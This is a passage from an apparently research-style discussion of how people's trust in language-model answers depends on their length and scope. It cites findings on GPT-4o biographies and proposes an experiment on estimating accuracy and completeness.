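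There is less evidence about breadth, but the effect of long explanations is concerning. GPT-4o's longer biographies had slightly lower claim accuracy than its shorter ones, and probably several times as many false claims. If readers trust a long overview more because of its length, they will be most confident in the answers with the most errors. However, Steyvers and colleagues studied explanations of a single answer, and say it is an open question whether their results apply to longer, open-ended ones. Some readers may also expect a long overview to contain a mistake or two.

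Vafa and colleagues found that a right answer can raise people's expectations for related questions. A good summary of someone's career might therefore make a reader trust the exact dates in it too much. Their survey didn't test this, because it used only questions with a single correct answer.

A direct test would ask a model for three things about each of several famous and obscure subjects: a single fact, an overview and a complete list. Before seeing the answers, participants would estimate how many of the claims would be true, how much would be missing and whether the whole answer would be correct. They would give these estimates separately because someone could correctly expect nearly every item on a list to be accurate without realising that a third of the items would be missing.
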